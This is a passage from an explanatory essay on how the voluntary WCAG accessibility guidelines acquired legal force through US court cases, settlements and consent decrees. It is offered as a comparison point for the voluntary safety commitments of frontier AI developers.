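# When voluntary technology commitments become binding: what digital accessibility law suggests about frontier AI safety commitments

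## Web accessibility guidelines and how voluntary standards gain legal force

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are an international technical standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an industry body that develops the web's common protocols, published the first version in May 1999 as voluntary advice. Since then, judges, regulators and public purchasers in the United States, the European Union and India have given it legal force, though unevenly and with some retreats. Lawyers use the term soft law for standards, guidelines and pledges that set expectations but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Soft law hardens when ignoring it begins to have legal consequences. WCAG has been hardening for more than 25 years, which makes it a useful comparison for the voluntary safety commitments of the companies that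 build the most capable AI models.

### Screen readers and the code beneath a page

Many blind people use the web through a screen reader, a program that reads a page's text aloud in synthesised speech or sends it to a braille display. The program works mainly from the page's code rather than its visual appearance, so it can reliably announce a heading, a link or a table only if the page's author marked it as one. Suppose a shop's website has a small picture of a basket that links to the checkout. The author can describe the link in the picture's "alt" attribute, a piece of text in the code, with words such as "Go to basket". A sighted customer won't notice if these words are missing, but a blind customer may hear only a meaningless file name or the word "image", and have no way of knowing that the picture leads to the checkout.

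Structural faults can also be invisible on the screen. An author can mark a section's title as a heading or simply enlarge the type, and the two look identical. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (1999) told authors to use heading markup for document structure, and warned them against using it just to change the size of the type or using tables just for page layout. These are serious faults for someone who hears a page one word at a time, because that person can only learn how the page is organized from its markup.

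The guidelines also cover captions for deaf users, pages that work without a mouse, and text that people with low vision can read. Tim Berners-Lee, then W3C's director, said at the launch that "technologically it is not a very high bar". W3C's *Fact Sheet for "Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 1.0"* (1999) described the extra cost of making a new site accessible as not significant, while the cost of repairing an old one depended on its size, its complexity and the tools used to build it.

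### Who wrote WCAG, and its four versions

According to W3C's *Development of Web Content Accessibility Guidelines*, the organisation set up a working group in late 1997, which worked through detailed discussion, consensus and public drafts. Two of the three editors, Wendy Chisholm and Gregg Vanderheiden, came from a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the third, Ian Jacobs, came from W3C. More than 300 member organisations could comment, and disability organisations, researchers and governments also took part in the drafting. Funding for the programme office behind the work came from US federal agencies, the European Commission, the Canadian government, IBM, Lotus, Microsoft and NCR.

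The launch announcement from W3C (1999) included many endorsements of the guidelines. IBM said it had already adopted most of the checklist for its own site. Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, committed to adopting the guidelines. Boeing praised them and admitted that its site did not yet fully comply. Nobody could have sued these companies for breaking their word to W3C, and W3C could not punish them.

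Version 1.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines had fourteen guidelines, each with a list of checkpoints assigned one of three priorities. Developers "must" satisfy Priority 1 checkpoints, because otherwise some group of people could not reach the information. They "should" satisfy Priority 2 checkpoints, because otherwise access would be difficult, and "may" satisfy Priority 3 checkpoints, without which access would be somewhat difficult. A page conformed at Level A if it met every Priority 1 checkpoint, at Double-A if it also met Priority 2, and at Triple-A if it met all three. Later versions keep the three levels, now written A, AA and AAA, but assign them directly to each requirement. Most laws and settlements have adopted Level AA.

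Version 2.0 followed in 2008, 2.1 in 2018 and 2.2 in October 2023. Version 2.0 made the biggest change, replacing the checkpoints with testable requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. Version 2.1 added, among other things, a contrast rule for icons and form controls. Version 2.2 added nine requirements and dropped one. e-Include's *WCAG 2.2 explained* describes the versions as backwards compatible, meaning that a page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0. The International Organization for Standardization adopted 2.0 as a standard in 2012 and 2.2 in October 2025, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*. WCAG 3.0, a successor with a new structure and new approaches to testing, was still a working draft in February 2026 (W3C, 2026).

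### What makes a requirement testable

The requirements in version 2 are called success criteria. W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2007) defines a success criterion as a statement that a tester can find either true or false when checking a given page. Version 1.0's checkpoints were also supposed to be specific enough for a reviewer to verify, but some were not. The contrast checkpoint, for example, required text and background colours to "provide sufficient contrast" for people with colour deficits or black-and-white screens. It gave no numerical threshold, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same grey text.

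Version 2.0 supplied the number. Success criterion 1.4.3, at Level AA, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between ordinary text and its background, and 3:1 for large text. The formula is:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 and L2 are the relative luminances of the lighter and darker colours. Relative luminance is brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the 0.05 accounts for stray light falling on the screen. Black on white therefore has a ratio of 1.05/0.05, or 21:1, the maximum.

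W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* shows how to calculate a colour's relative luminance from its red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255. Each value is divided by 255 to give c. If c is above 0.04045, it becomes ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4; otherwise, it becomes c / 12.92. The relative luminance is L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, where R, G and B are the three converted values.

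The grey that web designers write as #767676 has the value 118 for all three colours. Dividing by 255 gives 0.4627, and the next step in the formula gives 0.1812. Because the three weights add up to 1, this is also the grey's luminance. Its contrast ratio against white is 1.05/0.2312, or about 4.54, so text in this grey passes. The next lighter grey, #777777, has the value 119 and a luminance of 0.1845. Its ratio is about 4.48, so the text fails. Hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart by eye, and WebAIM's *Contrast and Color Accessibility* describes #777777 as a commonly used shade.

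The contrast minimum is purely numerical, but it had been in force for almost eight years before the working group settled whether a designer could round 4.48 up to 4.5. David MacDonald, a long-standing member, raised the question, and in October 2016 the group agreed that rounding was not allowed. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* now states that even 4.499:1 fails.

The 4.5:1 contrast threshold follows from a calculation, but it also depends on a choice about whom to protect. Older display standards recommended at least 3:1 for people with normal sight. People with 20/40 vision, typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so they need about 4.5:1 (3 × 1.5). The same reasoning for 20/80 vision leads to the 7:1 ratio at Level AAA. Text can meet the threshold and still be hard to read. W3C concedes that browsers can draw very thin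 letters much more faintly than the colour in the code, and WebAIM notes that WCAG has no method for measuring text over a gradient or photograph.

Other criteria need human judgement from the start. WCAG requires a text alternative to serve the same purpose as the image, which depends on why the image is there. Version 1.0 gave the example of a photograph of the Earth from space. If the picture is mostly decoration, "Photograph of the Earth as seen from outer space" may do. If it is there to teach geography, the text has to convey the geography. If it is a link, the right text is "Information about the Earth". A simple checker that only confirms the alt attribute isn't empty would pass the first description in all three cases, although that description would serve a blind user badly in two of them. In 1999, when an early checker called Bobby was about to be updated to test many of the checkpoints,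 W3C said that automated tools can give false positives and false negatives, and that a claim of conformance has to rest on manual checking as well.

In a lawsuit, a plaintiff can prove a contrast failure by calculating the contrast ratio, but a dispute over whether a description is good enough may need an expert witness.

### Soft law, hard law and where WCAG 1.0 stood

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000) defines "hard" and "soft" law more exactly, using three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Hard law is high on all three,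 or at least on obligation and delegation, while soft law covers the many weaker combinations.

They wrote mainly about treaties, but their model of hard law is a domestic statute that caps emissions of a pollutant, and their scheme applies fairly easily to websites.

WCAG 1.0 ranks about as low on obligation as a document can. Abbott and colleagues order the signs of obligation from strong to weak, placing recommendations and guidelines second to last and an explicit denial of any intent to be bound last. WCAG 1.0 was a set of guidelines, formally a "Recommendation", and W3C added in its fact sheet that it "is not a legislative body" and that the specification was not a regulation. The "must" in a Priority 1 checkpoint referred to the consequences for users if developers ignored it, and carried no legal penalty.

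Precision is harder to score, but moderate to high seems fair for version 1.0 in 1999, and clearly high for version 2.0 in 2008. Abbott and colleagues list technical standards as a typical case of high precision with low obligation and low delegation, and much of version 1.0 fits that description. "Provide a text equivalent for every non-text element" is clear about what to do, even if the quality of the text is open to argument. "Sufficient contrast" is much vaguer. Some checkpoints also applied only "until user agents" (browsers and similar software) could handle a problem, and developers had to work out whether they could yet. Abbott and colleagues compare a ban on reckless driving, which a court has to interpret after the event, with a speed limit, which is fixed in advance. The contrast rule was like the ban in version 1.0 and became more like a speed limit in version 2.0.

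Delegation was low because nobody had the authority to rule that a site had broken the guidelines. Site owners declared their own conformance, either by displaying a W3C icon or in a short statement naming the guidelines, the level and the pages covered. The working group could explain its own text, as it later did about rounding.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, by contrast, is a binding disability discrimination law that courts interpret and apply. Title II covers the services, programmes and activities of state and local governments, and Title III covers private businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. But the ADA lacked precise requirements for the web. *Statement in Support of Mandatory Comprehensive Digital Accessibility Regulations* (Horton and Greenfield, 2024) notes that architects and builders work to detailed technical standards under the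 Act, while its requirements for digital design are only partial.

WCAG gained legal force mostly by being combined with laws that required accessibility but lacked a measurable standard for it. W3C did not have to turn its guidelines into a statute. It had also made them easier to adopt by defining three conformance levels, which the fact sheet says exist "to facilitate reference by other organizations". A judge or an official who wanted a measurable version of "accessible" could write "Level AA" without drafting separate criteria.

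Voluntary standards do not inevitably become binding. Abbott and colleagues decline to predict whether rules grow more legalised over time. In their examples, the ozone treaties became more precise within two years, the whaling regime stayed about as legalised as before, and exchange-rate rules loosened. They also distinguish a rule's legal character from its effects, so an accessibility standard can become fully binding without improving any websites.

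### Six routes to legal force

Accessibility standards have acquired legal force by six main routes.

- A court can read the standard into a general duty, treating WCAG as the measure of equal access under a statute that never mentions websites.
- The parties to a dispute can write it into a settlement, as the US Justice Department did when its agreements with Uber and the pharmacy chain CVS named WCAG 2.1 Level AA.
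- Public bodies can make it a condition of purchase, a step that the Texas Education Agency had already recommended for online textbooks when WCAG 1.0 came out.
- A legislature or regulator can incorporate the standard by reference, which means that a binding rule names the outside document and so makes its contents compulsory.
- EU law can attach a presumption of conformity to a harmonised standard such as EN 301 549, which draws on WCAG, so that authorities presume a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.
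- A court can order a government to write binding rules where it had previously offered only advice, as India's Supreme Court has done.

Regulators can apply existing discrimination law to websites soon after a voluntary standard appears. Feingold's *Digital Accessibility Global Law and Policy* lists a ruling from 2000, a year after WCAG 1.0, in which Australia's Human Rights Commission applied a general disability discrimination act of 1992 to website accessibility. Incorporating a standard into law by reference gives more certainty but can tie the law to an old version. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which governs technology that US federal agencies buy and use, requires WCAG 2.0. The Justice Department's 2024 rule under Title II of the ADA requires WCAG 2.1, and W3C's newest version is 2.2. Horton and Greenfield complain that these differences confuse organisations that work across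 sectors and states. The versions are backwards compatible, so a site built to the newest one should also satisfy the older rules.

Developers of frontier AI models have also published documents describing how they will assess and manage severe risks. These documents had no legal force at first, but legislators have begun to attach duties to them. Accessibility law has been through 25 years of lawsuits, rules and reversals, so it provides a record for checking forecasts of how long such commitments will last and who will enforce them.

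## US lawsuits that applied disability law to private websites

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids disability discrimination in the "full and equal enjoyment" of the goods and services of "any place of public accommodation". In 1990 Congress defined a public accommodation by listing twelve categories of private business, with examples such as inns, restaurants, grocery stores, pharmacies, zoos and bowling alleys. Websites are not on the list, and WCAG appears in neither Title III nor its regulations. Blind and deaf people who sued over websites therefore had to persuade a judge that the Act covered websites at all, and then show that a particular site violated it, although no rule for private businesses defined an accessible site.

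A second provision matters in most of these cases. Under it, a business discriminates if it excludes disabled customers, or treats them differently, because it has not provided necessary "auxiliary aids and services". The business has a defence if providing them would fundamentally alter what it offers or impose an undue burden. Justice Department regulations require businesses to communicate effectively with disabled customers but let them choose how. For instance, a restaurant doesn't need a Braille menu if its waiters will explain the menu.

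Private plaintiffs who win under Title III can get an injunction requiring the defendant to fix the problem and may recover their lawyers' fees, but they can't get damages. In California they can claim damages too, because any violation of the ADA also violates the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act.

### Southwest and Target

Access Now, a Miami advocacy group, and Robert Gumson, who is blind, sued Southwest Airlines over its website, arguing that the airline's "virtual ticket counters" were inaccessible to them. Stanford CIS (2004), a centre for internet law, lists the faults: unlabelled graphics, poorly labelled tables, forms that blind people could not use, and no link for skipping the navigation menu.

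In 2002, Judge Patricia Seitz dismissed *Access Now, Inc. v. Southwest Airlines, Co.* Her two main reasons, quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Rejects ADA Claim Against Airline Web Site*, were that a public accommodation "must be a physical, concrete structure" and that covering virtual spaces would "create new rights without well-defined standards". WCAG was three years old by then, but no law required an airline to follow it.

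The plaintiffs appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In 2004 its judges declined to rule on the merits, though they called the question one "of substantial public importance", as quoted in JURIST's *Access Now v. Southwest Airlines [11th Circuit]* (2004). WilmerHale's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Company Websites* (2002) describes an earlier settlement in which Claire's Stores agreed to make its site accessible. The Florida court that approved the settlement acknowledged that no court had yet held that retailers' websites must be accessible.

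The National Federation of the Blind had more favorable facts when it sued Target in February 2006. Target had about 1,400 shops, and customers could use Target.com to look up opening hours, refill a prescription, order photo prints for collection or print coupons. The named plaintiff, a blind college student, compared prices online before going to physical stores, according to Weintraub's *Blind Internet Users Victorious in Discrimination Action Against Website* (2007). Target asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Title III covers only physical spaces and that discrimination away from the premises should count only if it kept someone from getting into a shop.

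In *National Federation of the Blind v. Target Corporation* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments. Title III applies to the services "of" a place of public accommodation, and the court refused to read "of" as "in". It reasoned that limiting the Act to physical entry would reduce it to requiring ramps, elevators and similar aids. Target.com was "heavily integrated" with the shops and in many ways worked as a gateway to them, so the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient connection, or nexus, between the site and a physical place. The court distinguished the Southwest case because Access Now had not alleged a connection to any physical place.

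Because of the nexus theory, the court dismissed the part of the plaintiffs' ADA claim that covered information and services on Target.com unconnected to the stores. An unlabelled button could therefore violate the ADA on a page of store coupons but not on a page unrelated to the stores.

Target also argued that it could give blind customers the same information by telephone. The court let the case continue, treating this as a defence Target could raise later. Internet Library reports that the court refused to order immediate changes because the parties disputed whether blind people could already use the site. In September 2007 the court certified a nationwide class. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Is Your Website Accessible to All* (2007) describes the class as claiming unequal access to Target's shops. The National Federation of the Blind (2008) announced a settlement in August 2008, which WSC's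 *NFB v. Target Corporation* lists as $6 million plus lawyers' fees. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether Target.com had violated the ADA.

### Netflix, a business with no shop

In *National Association of the Deaf v. Netflix, Inc.* (2012), the association and its fellow plaintiffs said that Netflix captioned only a small portion of its streaming titles and asked for captions on all of them. They could not rely on a nexus theory because the streaming service had no premises for customers to visit. Netflix asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling made before the parties have gathered evidence, but Judge Michael Ponsor refused.

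Ponsor sat in Massachusetts, so he was bound by *Carparts*, a 1994 First Circuit decision that public accommodations need not be physical structures. The appeals judges thought it irrational to protect people who buy a service in an office but not those who buy the same service by telephone or post. Ponsor saw no reason to treat the internet differently. Congress could not have listed streaming sites in 1990, but a House committee had written that accommodations should "keep pace with the rapidly changing technology of the times". The plaintiffs only had to fit Netflix into one of the Act's twelve general categories, and Ponsor thought it might count as a service establishment, a place of entertainment or a rental establishment. Netflix objected that people watch its films at home, while every example in the Act is a public place. Ponsor answered that this reading would also exempt plumbers,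 moving companies and pizza delivery.

Netflix also argued that later, more specific rules displaced the ADA. Under a 2010 statute on video accessibility, the Federal Communications Commission had set deadlines for captioning online programmes that had already appeared on television with captions. Ponsor disagreed, because a company could obey both the rules and the ADA, and he regarded the commission's timetable as a minimum for a diverse industry. He did not decide whether copyright would prevent Netflix from adding captions to other companies' films. Netflix later settled and agreed to provide captions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, so this case also ended without a finding of discrimination.

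### Winn-Dixie's defeat, victory and stalemate

Juan Carlos Gil, who is legally blind, had shopped at Winn-Dixie, a grocery chain in the south-eastern United States, for about fifteen years. Customers could not buy anything on the chain's website, but they could use it to find a shop, request a prescription refill for collection, or link coupons to a loyalty card so that the till applied the discount. Gil found that about 90 per cent of the site did not work with his screen reader, although he had used 500 to 600 other sites successfully. To refill a prescription, he had to tell the pharmacist what he needed without knowing who was standing nearby.

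After a two-day trial in *Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc.*, Judge Robert Scola (2017) ruled for Gil. He followed the reasoning in the Target case and found the website "heavily integrated" with the shops, so he did not have to decide whether a website could be a public accommodation on its own. He did not consider the cost of repair an obstacle. Gil's expert estimated it at $37,000 or less and Winn-Dixie had set aside $250,000, but the company had spent $2 million launching the site and $7 million rebuilding it for a rewards programme.

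Scola's injunction covered much more than the features Gil had tried to use. Winn-Dixie had to adopt a policy of conforming to WCAG 2.0, require the outside companies that ran parts of the site to conform too, train its web staff every year and run automated tests every three months. The injunction did not specify which of the three WCAG 2.0 conformance levels applied. Scola set it to expire after three years because he believed that Winn-Dixie sincerely intended to fix the site.

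In April 2021 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit reversed him. Writing for the majority in *Juan Carlos Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2021) held that a website cannot be a public accommodation, because every type of location in the Act's list is a tangible, physical place. She accepted that a website might still be an "intangible barrier" to a physical place, as in an earlier case about the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, where the only way to become a contestant was through an automated telephone line that deaf people could not use. Gil, by contrast, could refill prescriptions and redeem coupons in the shop, and had done so for years. Branch also declined to adopt the nexus test because she found no basis for it in the statute.

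Judge Jill Pryor dissented. The Act forbids treating disabled customers "differently" as well as excluding them, and Winn-Dixie let sighted customers order refills privately from home while Gil had to ask at the counter. Branch worried that on Pryor's view almost any convenience would become a "privilege" that a shop must provide equally. Branch also compared Gil to a sighted customer without internet access. Her worry is reasonable, but the comparison is weak because Winn-Dixie chose how to build its site and didn't cause any customer's lack of internet access. Pryor's reading seems closer to the words of the Act.

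In December 2021 the Eleventh Circuit's *Juan Carlos Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc* (2021) vacated both the panel's decision and the trial judgment because Scola's three-year injunction had expired during the appeal, leaving nothing to decide. Winn-Dixie asked the full court to reconsider, and in March 2022 the Eleventh Circuit's *Juan Carlos Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc* (2022) recorded that no judge had requested a vote on the matter.

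### Online-only businesses in 2026

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title III requires a physical place. A ruling by a federal appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region, so the answer depends on where the plaintiff sues.

| Appeals court | Must there be a physical place? | Position of an online-only business |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes Massachusetts) | No, since *Carparts* in 1994 | Covered, according to Ponsor |
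| Seventh (includes Illinois) | Probably not; a 1999 opinion extended the Act to "electronic space", but in a remark that did not decide the case | Probably covered |
| Third (includes Pennsylvania) | Yes, with a nexus for websites | Not covered |
| Sixth (includes Ohio) | Yes | Probably not covered |
| Ninth (includes California) | Yes, with a nexus for websites | Not covered |
| Eleventh (includes Florida) | No binding decision on websites since December 2021 | Unsettled on appeal, though several Florida trial judges have said no |

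According to Taylor Wessing, courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, have found that disability law might cover a website even if it has no connection to a physical place.

*August 2026 Accessibility Legal Update* (Nakata, 2026) describes three cases from a single month that show how much geography matters. In Pennsylvania, a man without a lawyer sued GoDaddy, which registers domain names and hosts websites, over access to his account and the deletion of his nonprofit's site. The judge dismissed his ADA claim permanently because he had dealt with the company only online, and redrafting the claim could not supply the missing physical place. The case had other weaknesses, including the judge's doubt that he had a disability, but the lack of a physical place was enough to end it.

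In Florida, a blind man who tests websites for accessibility won a default judgment against a clothing shop that had not defended itself. The judge asked whether the website was an "intangible barrier" to the physical store, and Nakata thinks very little connection between the two was needed. In New York, a blind tester suing a leather company had to show that he intended to return to its website. He lost because the judge concluded that he didn't, since the company had never stocked the Brazilian leather he said he wanted.

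The physical-place rule is hard to defend as policy. Two retailers could sell the same shoes through the same faulty checkout, and in California federal law would apply only to the one with physical shops. The best argument for the rule is that, as Branch wrote, extending the Act to websites is a task for Congress, which has not done so. Ponsor argued that Congress had deliberately written general categories so that it would not need to amend the Act.

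### Domino's and the fair-notice argument

In the Ninth Circuit, a company with shops could no longer easily argue that the ADA covered only physical places, so Domino's relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, had tried at least twice to order a customised pizza online, but his screen reader could not read Domino's website and app. He sued in September 2016 and asked the court to make Domino's comply with WCAG 2.0. The trial judge agreed that the ADA applied but dismissed the case. He thought imposing WCAG 2.0 would violate due process because Robles had not specified a conformance level and the Justice Department had issued no meaningful guidance. In his view, only regulations from the department could fix this.

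Domino's position is appealing because people should be able to find out what the law requires before a court holds them liable for breaking it. Domino's asked how it could have known which standard to build to. WCAG was a private document that no legislature had imposed on restaurants. The Justice Department had announced in 2010 that it was considering web rules, but abandoned the effort in December 2017.

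In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed the lower court. Judge John Owens, writing for the panel, first explained that the Constitution entitled Domino's to fair notice of its legal duties, "not a blueprint for compliance". The company had that notice, because the Americans with Disabilities Act had required full and equal enjoyment since 1990, and the Justice Department had said publicly since 1996 that Title III covered the websites of public accommodations. These duties are general, but a company can understand them, and courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate commerce than in criminal laws. Owens also cited earlier cases about street parking and pavements, in which cities had to provide access even though no regulation gave technical specifications for it.

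Domino's said that Robles wanted to hold it liable for failing to follow WCAG, a set of private guidelines. Owens replied that liability would come only from the Act. The trial court would have to decide whether the website and app communicated effectively with blind customers and gave them full and equal enjoyment of what Domino's sold. If not, the judge could order compliance with WCAG 2.0 as a remedy.

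The distinction affects what a plaintiff has to prove. If Domino's had shown its prices in #777777, a grey that narrowly fails WCAG's contrast test on a white background, that failure would not have helped Robles, because his screen reader does not depend on text colour. An unlabelled "Place order" button could have made Domino's liable, because it could have stopped him from ordering. A site could also pass many WCAG success criteria and still be unlawful if blind customers could not complete an order.

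Domino's best precedent was a case in which the Ninth Circuit had overturned an order requiring AMC, a cinema chain, to rebuild stadium-style cinemas. AMC had built many of them before the Justice Department announced how it read an ambiguous rule on wheelchair seating. Owens found Domino's case different because the seating rule was so unclear that appeals courts disagreed about it, and because Domino's did not claim that its website predated 1996. He also noted that the AMC decision had limited only the remedy, not liability, so Domino's objection was premature.

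Finally, Owens refused to make Robles wait for regulations. The Justice Department had dropped its rulemaking, so the regulations might never have come, and judges already interpret words such as "equal" and "effective" in other kinds of cases.

The Supreme Court declined to review the decision later in 2019. In *Guillermo Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC*, the trial judge, Jesus Bernal (2021), then granted Robles's motion in part. Robles had shown that he could not order through the website, and Bernal ordered Domino's to make it comply with WCAG 2.0. He left the claim about the app undecided, according to BCLP's *California Federal Court Holds Domino's Website Violates the ADA* (2021). PMQ, a pizza trade magazine, reports that he also rejected the argument that blind customers could order by telephone instead. Robles received $4,000 under California law. LFLegal's *Another Big Win in the Domino's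 Pizza Accessibility Saga* (2021) explains that Bernal did not consider WCAG 2.1 because it did not exist when Robles sued. WCAG 2.1 had been out for three years by the time of the order.

The best objection to Owens's distinction is that it matters much less to a company than to a judge. A web developer cannot test a page for "full and equal enjoyment". If the likely result of losing is an order to follow WCAG, a careful company will follow WCAG from the start, and the guidelines will work as a legal standard that no legislature or agency adopted. Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Accessibility Requirement for Websites and Apps Under ADA* criticizes the ruling for leaving companies and customers with little guidance on what counts as accessible. The remedy can also be much broader than the wrong. Robles proved that a blind man could not order a pizza, but WCAG 2.0 also covers matters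 such as colour contrast, which made no difference to him. And if due process limits remedies, as Owens accepted, then calling WCAG a remedy only postponed part of Domino's complaint.

Owens still seems right about liability. A company can recognize a problem without a contrast formula if its blind customers cannot place an order, and Domino's only began displaying a telephone number for screen-reader users after Robles sued. An injunction also mainly governs future conduct, so the company learns which standard to meet before it can be punished for missing it, and the $4,000 award was small for a national chain. The objection is stronger in borderline cases, where a site mostly works and the parties disagree about how much inconvenience amounts to discrimination. A company in that position may not learn what the law required until it has paid for the lawsuit.

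A regulation could reduce that uncertainty, but Minh Vu, a Seyfarth lawyer who writes about Title III, does not expect one for private businesses in the remaining two years of the Trump administration. Some disputes about notice would remain even if a regulation named WCAG. In April 2026 the Justice Department questioned its own web rule for state and local governments because the rule linked to a W3C page whose contents could change.

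## Settlements and the mass filing of accessibility lawsuits

No regulation under Title III of the ADA specifies how private businesses should make their websites accessible. But in 2000, companies and their lawyers began using WCAG as a working standard, first by writing it into settlements with disabled customers. Later, a small group of law firms filed thousands of accessibility lawsuits, which gave companies that had never signed such a settlement a financial reason to follow WCAG.

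### Bank of America and the early agreements

In 1994, blind people in California asked two lawyers, Lainey Feingold and Linda Dardarian, for help with cash machines they couldn't use on their own. Talks with Bank of America began the next year. Some of the same customers had set up modems and braille displays to bank from home, and in about 1998 they explained that online banking had to be accessible too. Feingold recalls in LFLegal's *The First U.S. Web Accessibility Agreement was Signed Twenty Years Ago* (2020) that neither lawyer had heard of website accessibility when the talks started.

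The two sides signed an agreement on 14 March 2000, ten months after WCAG 1.0 was published, without anyone having filed a lawsuit. Feingold calls this method structured negotiation, in which both sides choose a joint expert instead of paying for rival ones. The bank promised its "best efforts" to make each page of its new website meet WCAG's Priorities 1 and 2, or be accessible to people with vision impairments in some other way. The joint expert, Shawn Henry, would report on progress to the bank and its customers twice a year.

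The phrase "best efforts" gave Bank of America some leeway, but the bank had signed a contract that five named customers and the California Council of the Blind could enforce. The companies that praised WCAG at its launch in 1999 had made no enforceable promise. Pierce (2000) described the agreement on a W3C mailing list that May as the first "binding, enforceable agreement" by a corporation to make its web services accessible.

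LFLegal's *Bank of America California and Florida Agreement* (2000) denies any violation of the ADA and cannot be used as evidence against the bank except to enforce the agreement. In LFLegal's *Bank of America Accessible Mortgage Information Agreement* (2016), the bank accepted WCAG 2.0 Level AA without conceding that the ADA applied to it. A company could therefore adopt the technical standard without giving up its legal arguments, which probably made signing easier.

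Dozens of similar agreements followed, and later ones named newer versions of WCAG. LFLegal's list includes agreements with Rite Aid in 2008, which used Priorities 1 and 2 of WCAG 1.0, and with the stockbroker Charles Schwab, which used WCAG 2.0 AA in 2012 and 2.2 AA in 2024. Safeway agreed in 2013 to bring its grocery delivery site up to 2.0 AA and to remove a separate "Access Site". The parties could adopt a new version as soon as they agreed to it, whereas the federal purchasing rules still require version 2.0.

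### The H&R Block decree

In April 2013 the National Federation of the Blind and two individuals sued H&R Block, one of the largest tax preparers in the United States, in Massachusetts, alleging that blind people could not fully use its website for preparing and filing returns. The Justice Department joined the case on their side that December. In March 2014 the parties announced a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as its own order. No regulation required H&R Block to follow WCAG, but the Justice Department described version 2.0 as the recognized international industry standard and noted that it was freely available online.

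The full text, reproduced in Corada's *National Federation of the Blind and USA v. HRB Digital LLC*, is much more demanding than the bank's promise of best efforts. The website and online tax product had to meet WCAG 2.0 AA by 1 January 2015, in time for the next filing season, and the mobile apps a year later. The company's office map came from an outside supplier and did not conform, so the company got three years to offer an accessible alternative.

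H&R Block also had to run automated tests of its website every three months and have people with different disabilities test it at least once a year. An independent consultant approved by all the parties would evaluate the site every year, and the company had 90 days to adopt the consultant's recommendations. Accessibility bugs had to get the same priority as bugs that caused an equivalent loss of function for other customers. Managers had to consider accessibility in the performance reviews of web staff.

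The company paid $22,500 to each of the two individuals and a $55,000 civil penalty to the government. If it broke the decree, the plaintiffs or the Justice Department could notify it, wait up to 30 days for a response, try to negotiate, and then go back to court.

H&R Block denied breaking the law, and the judge approved the decree without a trial or a ruling on whether the company had. The decree lasted five years and bound only the company, its subsidiaries, and the people who worked for them. Blind customers of a rival tax preparer could not cite it as precedent that Title III requires WCAG. The decree didn't fully protect H&R Block, because other customers could still bring their own claims.

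Lawyers read the decree as a signal anyway. InfoLawGroup's *DOJ Consent Decree Provides Guidance on Web Accessibility Compliance Under ADA* (2014) suggested that the decree might show what the department's forthcoming guidance would contain. The department used the same standard elsewhere, for example in a settlement under which a clerk of courts agreed to pay $10,000 and receive training on WCAG 2.0 AA. It abandoned its planned web rule for private businesses in 2017, so for years its settlements were among the best clues to what it expected. Companies could fairly complain about this, because an agency that writes a regulation usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from everyone affected, whereas H&R Block's competitors had no say in its settlement.

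### Why a company settles a weak case

Most accessibility lawsuits have much less at stake than the H&R Block case. Under Title III, a winning plaintiff can recover legal fees but not damages. California's Unruh Act adds damages of at least $4,000 for each violation, and Guillermo Robles received $4,000 from Domino's. A defendant that wins usually still pays its own lawyers, because courts order an ADA plaintiff to cover those fees only if the suit was frivolous.

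The company's choice comes down to simple arithmetic:

expected cost of fighting = D + p × A

A business that fights an accessibility lawsuit has an expected cost of D + pA, where D is the cost of its own defence, p is the chance that it loses, and A is what it would then owe the other side in damages and fees. Suppose a blind customer sues a small Californian shop over its online checkout. The shop's lawyer expects to charge $30,000 to fight the case and thinks the shop has a 25 per cent chance of losing. If it loses, it will owe $4,000 in damages and $40,000 for the plaintiff's lawyers. The expected cost of fighting is $30,000 + 0.25 × $44,000, or $41,000, so the shop accepts the plaintiff's offer to settle for $12,000. Only the $4,000 comes from the law, and the other figures are illustrative.

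The shop should settle even if it is certain to win, because the defence alone costs $30,000. Removing the $4,000 in damages lowers the shop's expected cost only to $40,000, so a suit for an injunction and fees can produce almost the same settlement. The damages matter more to the plaintiff, who would otherwise get no money from winning.

A law firm can reuse most of a complaint. If each new lawsuit costs the firm $1,500, including the court's filing fee, 100 lawsuits cost $150,000. If 70 of the defendants settle for $12,000 each and the firm drops the other 30 cases, the firm and its clients collect $840,000.

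This arithmetic is the same whether or not anyone repairs the checkout. A settlement can require repairs, but checking them takes the plaintiff's lawyer time that may not be paid for. The H&R Block decree addressed this by requiring the company to pay for tests and an outside consultant, and requiring that the results go to people who could take the company back to court.

### How many lawsuits there are

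The longest-running yearly count comes from Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses in these cases. Two of its lawyers searched a court news service for keywords, then checked thousands of entries by hand to remove cases that were not about accessibility (Launey and Vu, 2026). The table shows their figures for website accessibility lawsuits in federal courts.

| Year | United States | New York | Florida | California |
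|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 9 |
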